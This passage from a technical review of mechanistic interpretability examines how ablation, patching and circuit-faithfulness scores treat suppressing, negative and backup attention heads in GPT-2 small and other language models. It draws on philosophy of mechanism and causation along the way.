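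Anderson calls such inhibition an enabling constraint, a physical relationship that changes the relative probabilities of what a system might do and so gives it a function. Handcuffs only reduce what a person can do, whereas the inhibition in the retina, by reducing what a ganglion cell responds to, makes the cell's activity carry information about direction.

In a published commentary, Kohler replies that ordinary mechanistic explanation can cover the case if one treats the whole arrangement of cells, rather than the branch alone, as the system that selects a direction. Kohler cites a model of the mouse retina in which two types of excitatory cell respond with different delays and connect to different parts of the branch. No component in the model is selective by itself, so Kohler attributes the selectivity to all of them together.

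Anderson accepts that one can describe the retina this way but objects that the systems neuroscientists study would become larger and less precise, and that every system would coincide with its mechanism by definition. An experiment also supports attributing selectivity to the starburst branch, which still prefers one direction when drugs block the inhibition from its neighbours. Anderson argues that if the branch can select a direction without this inhibition, it should still count as doing so when the inhibition helps. The experiment also suggests that the branch does not strictly need this inhibition, whereas the ganglion cells depend on it.

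Anderson and Kohler agree that an explanation of direction selectivity has to mention the inhibitory cells, but they disagree about whether those cells are components of the selective system. Anderson's view therefore gives no reason to leave suppressors out of a mechanistic explanation.

In the indirect object task, the system that prefers "Mary" is normally the whole model, which includes every attention head. Anderson compares this to the relationship between a car and its drive-train. The distinction between system and mechanism matters more when researchers explain a single head. Head 9.6 attends to "Mary" largely because the S-Inhibition Heads, which are not part of it, reduce its attention to "John", much as starburst cells make a ganglion cell selective. However, Anderson introduced enabling constraints partly for relationships that hold at one time and in both directions. The S-Inhibition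 Heads act in earlier layers than the heads they influence, so an ordinary causal description is enough for them.

The negative heads fit Anderson's account less well. They change the relative probabilities of the model's possible outputs, but an enabling constraint is supposed to be necessary for the function it enables, and the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability without them.

### Mechanisms that control other mechanisms

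Some philosophers of biology hold that standard accounts of mechanism overlook control. In their view, a controller is a mechanism that acts on an adjustable constraint in another mechanism. James Watt's steam engine governor is a simple example. As the engine's flywheel speeds up, a pair of spinning arms swings outwards and partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The engine would run without the governor, but its speed would vary with the load.

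Cells have a similar control. They obtain energy by breaking down glucose and store some of that energy in a molecule called ATP. When ATP is plentiful, it slows an enzyme early in the process, so the cell does not waste glucose. A description that omitted this control would wrongly imply that the cell keeps breaking down glucose until none is left.

Head 10.7 resembles the governor because it responds to copying by earlier layers and counteracts it. But the governor changes how much steam enters the engine, while head 10.7 can only subtract from the logit that the Name Mover Heads raise. It cannot reduce the activity of those heads, because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order.

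The S-Inhibition Heads are more like a railway switch, another adjustable constraint, because they change which name the Name Mover Heads copy. They can control the copying mechanism and also be part of the larger mechanism that chooses the indirect object, so a controller can also be a component.

### What a circuit diagram would show

A philosopher who follows Craver would decide what belongs in a circuit diagram by the phenomenon it is meant to explain. A diagram of how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names would include the S-Inhibition Heads and could omit heads 10.7 and 11.10. A diagram of how the model arrives at its probabilities would include all of these heads. Either diagram should state what the researchers held fixed, such as the MLP layers.

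The arrows would also need explaining. Woodward describes a diagram of gene regulation in sea urchin embryos that researchers made by disrupting genes and recording which others changed. An arrow shows that one gene's activity depends on another's, but not how, so the researchers proposed adding equations with "and", "or" and "not". An unsigned edge between two attention heads has the same limitation, and adding a plus or minus sign would not always be enough. The equation for the "x and not y" gate shows that y has an effect only when x is present, which a minus sign alone would omit.

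Anderson's view would call for two boundaries, one around the system that shows the behaviour and another around the mechanism responsible for it. In a diagram of head 9.6, the S-Inhibition Heads would fall outside the first boundary and inside the second, whereas Kohler would draw one boundary around everything.

A diagram based on control would use one kind of arrow for steps in a process and another for influences that regulate it. The path from the name "Mary" through the Name Mover Heads to the output would be a process. The S-Inhibition Heads would have a regulating arrow to the Name Mover Heads' attention, and the negative heads would have one to the logit of "Mary". This would show that the two groups suppress different things, which a diagram with one kind of unsigned arrow would not show.

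## What ablation shows about suppressing, silent and backup components

Researchers find suppressors mainly through ablation, but an ablation can miss a suppressor if the replacement value is close to the original one. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components compensate for its loss.

### The gate under ablation

The gate for "x and not y", z = ReLU(x − 2y), is small enough to check by hand. Let x be 1 and y be 0, so that z is 1. A researcher who wants to know whether y matters replaces its value and recomputes z:

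| Replacement for y | Gate's total input | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 (mean ablation) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (y's value on another input) | −1 | 0 |

Depending on the value that replaces it, y seems to have no effect on z, to account for half of it, or to control it completely. Zero ablation changes nothing because y was already zero. Setting y to 1 is more informative because it shows that z is active only when y is not.

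The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If y is present in a quarter of the reference inputs, its average is 0.25. If it is present in half, its average is 0.5, which reduces z to 0, just as if y were fully present. If y never occurs in the reference set, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. The size of the effect therefore partly reflects how common y is in the reference set. For a feature that is either present or absent, the average is also a value the component never takes.

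Now let x and y both be 1, so that y suppresses z. Setting y to zero raises z from 0 to 1, so zero ablation finds the suppressor in this case. Setting z to zero changes nothing, because z is already 0. But if a later component is active only when z is inactive, z's inactivity helps explain the output, and setting z to zero does not reveal this. To reveal it, the researcher has to make z active, for example by copying in its value from an input where x is 1 and y is 0.

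The effect of ablating y depends on the input as well as the replacement value. When x is 0, z is 0 regardless of y, so replacing y with 0 or 1 has no effect. Only inputs that contain x can reveal that y inhibits the gate.

Zero ablation is therefore a reasonable test for a suppressor that is active on the input being studied. For a silent component, the replacement activation should come from an input that activates it. Such an input is easy to find for two features a researcher already suspects, but much harder to find for a model with many thousands of components, where the dataset may not contain it.

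### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on one scale. They take two inputs with opposite right answers. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on the two inputs, and let Δ be its activation on the second minus its activation on the first. Replacing its activation on the first input with a value v then amounts to a dose of

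λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the component keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 its value favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite input. If y is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, replacing y with v on the first input gives a dose of λ = 1 − 2v. Zero ablation then gives a dose of 1, which leaves the component unchanged. Replacing y with a mean of 0.25 gives a dose of 0.5, and replacing it with 1 gives a dose of −1.

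With the usual methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from one pair of inputs to the next, so researchers do not choose it. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose for mean ablation of two Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name in the indirect object task. The median was close to 0 for both heads, as one would hope. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1, beyond both of the head's values on the two sentences, for 40% of sentence pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9. An average over many sentences can therefore mix mild ablations with extreme ones.

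### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The results of noising and denoising also depend on how components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all of its inputs do. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' separate contributions add up.

They prove that noising finds every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, that denoising does the reverse, and that both find every input of an ADDER gate. The AND and OR cases match the two toy circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda used to show that the methods are not symmetric.

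This matters for automated searches, most of which rely on noising. Some remove one connection at a time and leave it out permanently if the output hardly changes. When such a search reaches an OR gate with two inputs, removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it. Removing the second then does have an effect, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit performs the task but includes only one of the inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search.

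Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, connections that only denoising finds as OR, and connections that both find as ADDER. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. The labels are only reliable if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND.

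### How "not" can pass for "and"

According to Chen and colleagues, any circuit can be represented as a combination of these three gates. But if we treat the gates' inputs as levels of activity, none of them can express "not", because more input never produces less output. The same is true of any combination of the gates, by the argument that applied to networks with non-negative weights. So no combination can express "x and not y", whose output falls when y appears.

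The method would still label this gate. Suppose the normal input is x = 1 and y = 0, where z is 1, and the changed input is x = 0 and y = 1, where z is 0.

- Noising x gives x = 0 and y = 0, so z falls to 0. Noising y gives x = 1 and y = 1, so z again falls to 0.
- Denoising x gives x = 1 and y = 1, so z stays at 0. Denoising y gives x = 0 and y = 0, so z again stays at 0.

Corrupting either input breaks the output, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one does not bring it back. An AND gate behaves the same way, and the label fits in the sense that, among these combinations, z has its normal value only when x and y both have theirs. But y's normal value is 0, and y inhibits z, so the label is misleading if readers take "AND" to mean that both components excite z.

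The label also depends on which input the researcher treats as normal. If the researcher swaps the normal and corrupted inputs, z is normally 0. Corrupting either x or y alone then leaves z at 0, and restoring either one alone returns it to 0, so the same gate now looks like an OR gate.

Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues describe the Name Mover Heads' inputs from S-Inhibition Heads and Induction Heads as an AND gate. This label correctly shows that the Name Mover Heads need the S-Inhibition Heads, but not that the S-Inhibition Heads help by making the Name Mover Heads attend less to the repeated name.

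The missing sign is easy to recover in the toy gate, where noising raises y from 0 to 1 and lowers z from 1 to 0. Chen and colleagues mainly measure the change in the output by KL divergence, which is never negative and so doesn't show whether the output rose or fell. For single neurons, recording whether each activation rose or fell would be enough. An attention head's output is a vector, so a researcher would first have to choose a direction to measure, such as the one that raises the logit of "John".

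Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the gap between noising and denoising as a quantity worth measuring. They call it the interaction:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model being in its normal state. It is 1 for each input of a simple AND gate, −1 for each input of an OR gate, and 0 for each input of an ADDER gate. With the first choice of normal input above, it is also 1 for both inputs of "x and not y", so its sign does not separate excitation from inhibition either.

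Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions, and so do the two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the right name. The researchers then removed heads in pairs. Each head that detects the repetition helps less once an S-Inhibition Head is gone, as one would expect of an AND gate. The negative heads' effects on the logit difference also shrink without S-Inhibition Head 8.6, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41, probably because the Name Mover Heads copy the right name less strongly and there is less to suppress. They conclude that only the relationship between the repetition-detecting heads and the S-Inhibition Heads fits the description in terms of AND and OR.

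### Backup heads and preemption

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three Name Mover Heads, which GPT-2 small uses to name the indirect object, reduces the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Other heads make up for most of the loss, including the eight that Wang and colleagues named Backup Name Mover Heads. Researchers call this compensation self-repair when it happens in the same run as the ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the Hydra effect when they found that later layers of a language model compensate for the removal of an earlier one.

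Philosophers call a similar problem preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The bottle's breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw caused it. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that Suzy's throw had no effect.

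The gate for "x and not y" can serve as a backup. Let p be a primary component and b its backup:

p = x, b = ReLU(x − 2p), output = p + b

If x is 1, p is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. When a researcher sets p to zero, b rises to 1 and the output is still 1. Setting b to zero in the intact network also leaves the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only when the researcher sets both to zero.

This differs from an OR gate whose inputs are both active, where denoising finds both inputs. Here, if the changed input has x = 0, denoising finds p, because restoring p alone brings the output back to 1. But it misses b, which is 0 on both the normal and the changed input, so patching it changes nothing. Noising misses both p and b.

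Name Mover Head 9.9 resembles p. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Corrupting it in a normal run lowers the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop of any head.

A backup that is completely dormant is even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model may not distinguish it from an irrelevant component. For example, the toy network could have another neuron that is never active but has the same connection to the output as b. When x is 1, this neuron and b are both at zero, removing either has no effect, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. They differ only after the researcher removes p, which activates b but not the other neuron.

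### When nothing is left to suppress

Self-repair can also happen without a backup. Suppose some heads copy "Mary" and add 3 to its logit, and a later head subtracts half of whatever they add. Together they raise the logit by 1.5. Removing the copying heads takes away the 3, but the later head then has nothing to suppress, so it no longer subtracts 1.5. The logit falls by 1.5 rather than 3, even though no component has taken over the copying.

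McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in the indirect object task works this way. For each component after the Name Mover Heads, they compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing those heads, then divided the change by the sum of all components' changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total, almost all of it through copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads have copied.

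Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which react to the Name Mover Heads in the opposite way:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a name when Name Mover Heads copy it | More | Less |
| Effect on the logit of a name they attend to | Lower it | Raise it |
| After the Name Mover Heads are gone | Suppress less | Copy more |

Both changes increase the logit of the right name, so a researcher who looks only at the output cannot distinguish them. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream that directly raises the name's logit accounts for little of this response, as with head 10.7 on ordinary text.

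Head 10.7 can change from harmful to helpful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that its effect on the logit difference is +0.27 once the Name Mover Heads are removed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a gradual version of the same process in Pythia-410M, another small language model. Retrieval heads draw on information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one by one, copy suppression weakened and the backup response grew. By the tenth removal, copy suppression had almost disappeared.

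Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. The researchers intervened on these core neurons at a range of strengths and measured the contributions of 81 directions written by later neurons and attention heads.

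Most of the later components' contributions changed gradually as the core signal weakened, roughly along a straight line. A component that acts only after a failure would show a different pattern, in which its contribution stays the same until the core signal has weakened to a certain level and then rises. The toy backup b behaves this way, staying at 0 until p has fallen to 0.5. For 68 of the 81 directions the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those directions worked against the core neurons. These 52 mostly opposed the right verdict in the intact model and opposed it less as the core signal weakened. When the researchers pushed the core neurons far enough towards the wrong verdict, many of the 52 supported the right one.

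This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components, but weaker evidence for an exact straight line, since Ahmad and colleagues found that a slightly curved function predicted the intermediate doses better. They had also chosen the directions for their connection to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion that opposes the core may be different elsewhere in the models. Their results come from one task with a one-word answer, which is not enough to overturn the conclusion of an earlier and broader study by Rushing and Nanda that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

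### Removing components together

The direct way to expose a backup is to remove it together with the primary component. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Mover Heads together with the documented backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The contrast is greater in the toy network, where removing p or b alone does no damage but removing both destroys the output.

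Knowing which components to remove together is difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they already had a hypothesis about what the Name Mover Heads do and removed those heads as a group.

Gong and colleagues' method also starts from a known group, the Name Mover Heads. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the Name Mover Heads in place and then without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A head that is important in both conditions therefore gets a low score. The method ranks a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

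The backups seem to respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, and the ranking did worse than guessing. They also removed the Name Mover Heads while holding the documented backups at their normal outputs to keep them from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the eight top-ranked heads instead lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that the documented backups do not account for all of the repair.

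Joint ablation can also reverse the apparent role of a group of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 26 heads of the circuit for indirect objects lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help a little when the circuit is intact, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Whether these heads count as negative components therefore depends on which other heads the researcher has already removed.

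### Holding later components fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) borrows another solution from the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. To test whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Given that fact, the bottle would have stayed intact if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw makes a difference.

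The facts that one holds fixed are called witnesses. In a neural network, the witnesses are components that come after the ablated ones, and the researcher pins them to the values they had before the ablation. If Y is the logit difference, M the ablated components and W the witnesses, the noising effect of M becomes

Y(normal input, M normal, W normal) − Y(normal input, M changed, W normal)

All other components respond as usual. In the toy network, setting p to 0 while holding b at 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so p is credited with the full output.

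Researchers seldom know in advance which components will compensate. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore proposes drawing many random sets of components to ablate, together with random sets of later components to hold fixed, and averaging the results. In GPT-2 small this reverses the order of the two groups of heads:

| Effect on the logit difference | Name Mover Heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Each group scored alone | 0.14 | 0.74 |
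| With witnesses held fixed | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Scored alone, the backups look about five times as important as the Name Mover Heads they are supposed to replace. The Name Mover Heads score low because other heads compensate for their removal. A completely dormant backup would score zero, so the backups must already do some useful work in the intact model. Consistent with this, Gong and colleagues found that the backups together directly contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before the Name Mover Heads are removed and 1.68 afterwards.

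The higher score for the Name Mover Heads comes from holding negative heads fixed as well as backups, because the witnesses can include both. In the earlier example, the copying heads added 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the suppressing head subtracted 1.5. If a researcher removes the copying heads but holds the suppressing head at its normal output, the suppressing head still subtracts 1.5, even though no head is raising the logit. The logit then falls by 3, compared with 1.5 when the suppressing head could respond.

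The copying heads supply 3, but the model would lose only 1.5 without them. Which figure better measures their importance depends on the purpose. A researcher describing what the heads do in an ordinary run has reason to prefer the first, while someone who plans to delete them needs the second. Measuring the first also requires putting the model in an artificial state, because a copy-suppressing head would not normally be active with nothing to suppress.

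Holding components fixed has not so far produced clearly better circuits. In an automated search by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, holding all the available witnesses fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on two other measures. One reason may be that the search already ablates several heads at once, which exposes some of the same interactions.

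### Whether a masked backup is an inhibited one

*Slaying the Hydra* describes a primary component as inhibiting the activation of its backup. This is literally true in the toy network, where p lowers b's input through a negative weight. In the bottle story, however, Suzy does nothing to Billy or his rock, which flies just as it would have anyway and arrives after the bottle has broken.

A network can contain this kind of masking too. For example, suppose two components, p and b, are both at 1, and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − b), which cannot rise above 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, so each masks the other's effect, but neither lowers the other's activity and neither is a suppressor. To find out whether a masked backup is also inhibited, a researcher has to remove the primary component and measure the backup's own activity as well as the output.

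For some backup heads in GPT-2 small, the evidence does point to inhibition. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that when Name Mover Heads copy a name, backup heads attend to it less. The heads that most promote the right answer would then also suppress the backups. Normalisation could produce a similar effect, because removing a large contribution to the residual stream makes the remaining ones relatively larger. But when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of it.

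Some of the other heads labelled as backups do not seem to act as backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect with or without the Name Mover Heads. Head 10.2 is closer to a real backup, as its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. The effect of head 11.2 changes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it is a negative component in the intact model and a helpful one after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues used a different method and also found that 11.2 and 10.2 responded most strongly among the backup heads. Head 10.10 responded very weakly, and 10.1 had no measurable response.

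Their measure cannot settle the question by itself. A head has a negative slope if it contributes less to the right answer when the Name Mover Heads' signal is stronger. This is true both of a suppressor that they excite and of a helper that they inhibit, much as two networks with different signs on their weights can compute the same function. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for 11.2. But the Name Mover Heads make 10.7 more active rather than inhibiting it, and it then lowers the logit of the name.

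The inhibition may also be indirect. In the experiments on Pythia-410M, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. If the retrieval heads inhibited the backup heads directly, this should have released the backup heads, but they contributed about as much as before or slightly less. They became more helpful only when the researchers removed the retrieval heads completely. Any inhibition in that model therefore probably passes through other components, and a single inhibitory edge from the retrieval heads to their backups would misdescribe it.

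## How circuit scores count components that work against the task

After measuring what each component does under ablation, researchers decide which components to keep in the circuit, and most then judge the circuit by its faithfulness. Because a negative component lowers the model's score on the task, a circuit that leaves it out can score higher than the whole model. Some scoring methods reward a circuit for exceeding the model's score, and others penalise it.

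### Circuits that outscore the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), define the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is usually the logit difference. To calculate m(circuit), they give every component outside the circuit the value it takes on a counterfactual input, and for m(empty) they do this to every component in the model. An f of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and an f of 1 means its logit difference equals the model's.

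The score f can exceed 1. If a circuit omits a component that lowers m, the numerator rises but the denominator stays the same, because the full model still contains that component.

GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect object task reaches 87% of the model's logit difference with the two Negative Name Mover Heads and 114% without them. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the size of the gap between circuit and model, which is 0.46 with the negative heads and 0.51 without them, so including them barely changes the score. They also tested a simpler circuit with no negative or backup heads and fewer of the heads that detect the repeated name, and its gap was only 0.1. The gap is probably so small because the simpler circuit also lacks some heads that help with the task, which partly offsets the effect of leaving out the negative heads.

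Faithfulness also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. For example, some studies replaced whole components while others replaced single connections, and some used averages while others used values from another input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

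### Two scores for two questions

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that make a model good at a task, while others wanted to find every component with a measurable effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate score for each.

Both scores evaluate a method of finding circuits rather than a single circuit. The method ranks the model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the scores are

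CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It keeps rising when f goes above 1, so it rewards a circuit for outscoring the model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It penalises overshooting and undershooting equally.

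The phenomenon a researcher wants to explain determines which score is right, just as it determines which components belong to a mechanism. Researchers can use CPR to study which components help the model do the task, and CMD to study how the model produces its actual behaviour, good or bad.

The two scores conflict on negative components, but not on all suppressors. The S-Inhibition Heads suppress attention to the repeated name, but they raise the logit difference, so including them improves both scores.

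### An example with three heads

Suppose a model has three heads whose effects on the logit difference are additive. Head A contributes +3, B contributes +1 and C contributes −2, so the model's logit difference is 2. If the empty circuit scores 0, f for any circuit is the sum of its heads' effects divided by 2.

Ranking the heads by signed effect gives the order A, B, C, and by magnitude gives A, C, B.

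| Heads in the circuit | f, ranked by signed effect | f, ranked by size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (A) | 1.5 (A) |
| 2 | 2 (A, B) | 0.5 (A, C) |
| 3 | 1 (A, B, C) | 1 (A, C, B) |
| Average f (CPR) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average distance from 1 (CMD) | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Ranking by signed score gives the better CPR because it leaves out C for as long as possible. Ranking by absolute score gives the better CMD because it includes C early, which avoids the largest overshoot. Mueller and colleagues therefore rank connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

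However, a circuit can have a good CMD without including the negative components. Suppose instead that the heads contribute +2, +3 and −3. The model's logit difference is again 2, and a circuit containing only the +2 head matches it exactly, so its f is 1. The circuit omits the two heads with the largest effects, but those effects cancel.

### Results on the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four language models and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Exact edge patching replaces each connection's value in turn and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much faster, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the normal and counterfactual inputs. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) trains a mask that removes as many connections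 as possible while keeping the model's predictions about the same. Information flow routes involve no intervention and only compare the vectors that components write and read. These are the results for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
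| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Averaged across all the models and tasks, the version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs did best on both scores. Exact patching did well on GPT-2 small but not on Qwen-2.5, where its CMD was 0.49 compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is so slow. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

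The two scores for EAP-IG cannot come from the same circuits. If f averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, yet the CMD is only 0.03. The scores come from different rankings, so a method can have a good CPR and a good CMD without producing any circuit that does well on both. UGS gives every connection a positive score, so its signed and absolute rankings are identical. Its CPR of 0.97 and CMD of 0.03 can therefore come from one set of circuits, whose behaviour stays close to the model's at almost every size.

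### Too many negative connections

Ranking by absolute score also has a drawback. In the three-head example, it adds the −2 head second, before the +1 head, and f drops from 1.5 to 0.5. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) found that this kind of ranking can select too many negative connections in real models, which makes the circuits less faithful.

Their remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit, which they call the positive-negative ratio, for the connections with the highest positive scores and fill the remaining places by absolute score. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, this method lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on validation data. Across six combinations of model and task, however, it improved CMD in three and worsened CMD in the other three.

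For the final test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the ratio with an optimisation method that chooses all the connections at once instead of working backwards from the output. CMD improved only slightly in four of the six cases, falling from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 small. The ratio may have contributed little to this improvement, because adding it to the optimisation method had left the validation score unchanged in four of the six cases. The best ratio also varied with the model and task, so they had to tune it separately for each.

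A connection's score can also change sign depending on the data sample. Nikankin and colleagues calculated the scores on ten resampled versions of the data and found that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. Keeping only connections with a consistent sign improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, so the removed connections were sometimes important for matching the model's behaviour.

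*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, covers eight methods from three teams. Nikankin and colleagues' submission did especially well on CMD. Another team's method, which averages the scores of four existing methods, achieved most of the highest CPR scores. On the indirect object task with GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.89 for Nikankin and colleagues' submission.

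### How much of a high score is overshoot

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that can reach a much higher CPR by training a ranking directly to maximise the logit difference at many circuit sizes. It took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Taken literally, an f of 5.6 means that the circuit's logit difference is more than five times the model's, when both are measured relative to the empty circuit.

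Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high f at some circuit sizes can hide a low f at others. CPR also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the weight falls on circuits with at least 50% of the components, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 because f rises from roughly 0 to 1 over that range.

They therefore propose another score, compactness, which counts how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one and puts more weight on small circuits. This removes the reward for overshooting. But most negative components then have no effect on the score, because they reduce the model's preference for "Mary" without reversing it.

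In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka circuits with circuits from their own method, which scores components in sets, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits scored higher on CPR, but most of that advantage came from overshoot. They did worse on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24 for the circuits from the set-scoring method. The rankings differ because CPR counts exceeding the model as success and CMD does not.

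Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to cap f at 1 and give more weight to small circuits. The capped score ignores overshoot, so there is still no reason to include a negative component. In the three-head example, capped f would be 1, 1 and 1 for the signed ranking but 1, 0.5 and 1 for the ranking by size. Signed ranking also scored higher in their experiments when they ranked heads by exact patching, with capped faithfulness averaging 0.59 for signed effects and 0.50 for absolute effects.

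They also measure how much the model's performance falls when researchers remove the circuit. Signed rankings do better on this measure too, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.56. This is unsurprising, because removing a negative head usually raises performance, which makes the circuit look less necessary.

### Which heads a method finds

The choice of method also affects which components are included in the circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats Wang and colleagues' 26 heads as the correct circuit and tests how well different methods recover them. Its own method, SCA, uses the geometry of the task's gradients. SCA ranks the three Name Mover Heads at an average position of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG, but is worse at finding the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Its overall precision is 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the attribution methods.

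This reference list includes negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, so a ranking that puts negative heads last loses points for missing them, even though leaving them out would raise CPR.

Changes that seem minor can also alter the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that an automated search that removes connections one at a time finds substantially different circuits if it considers the heads within each layer in a different order. EAP has no such random step, but the circuits it finds for the indirect object task change with the names in the sentences. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) separates this kind of sensitivity from ordinary noise in a model that processes images and text. The lists of the top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. When the researchers read the heads' attention from different tokens, the lists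 typically shared only 49.

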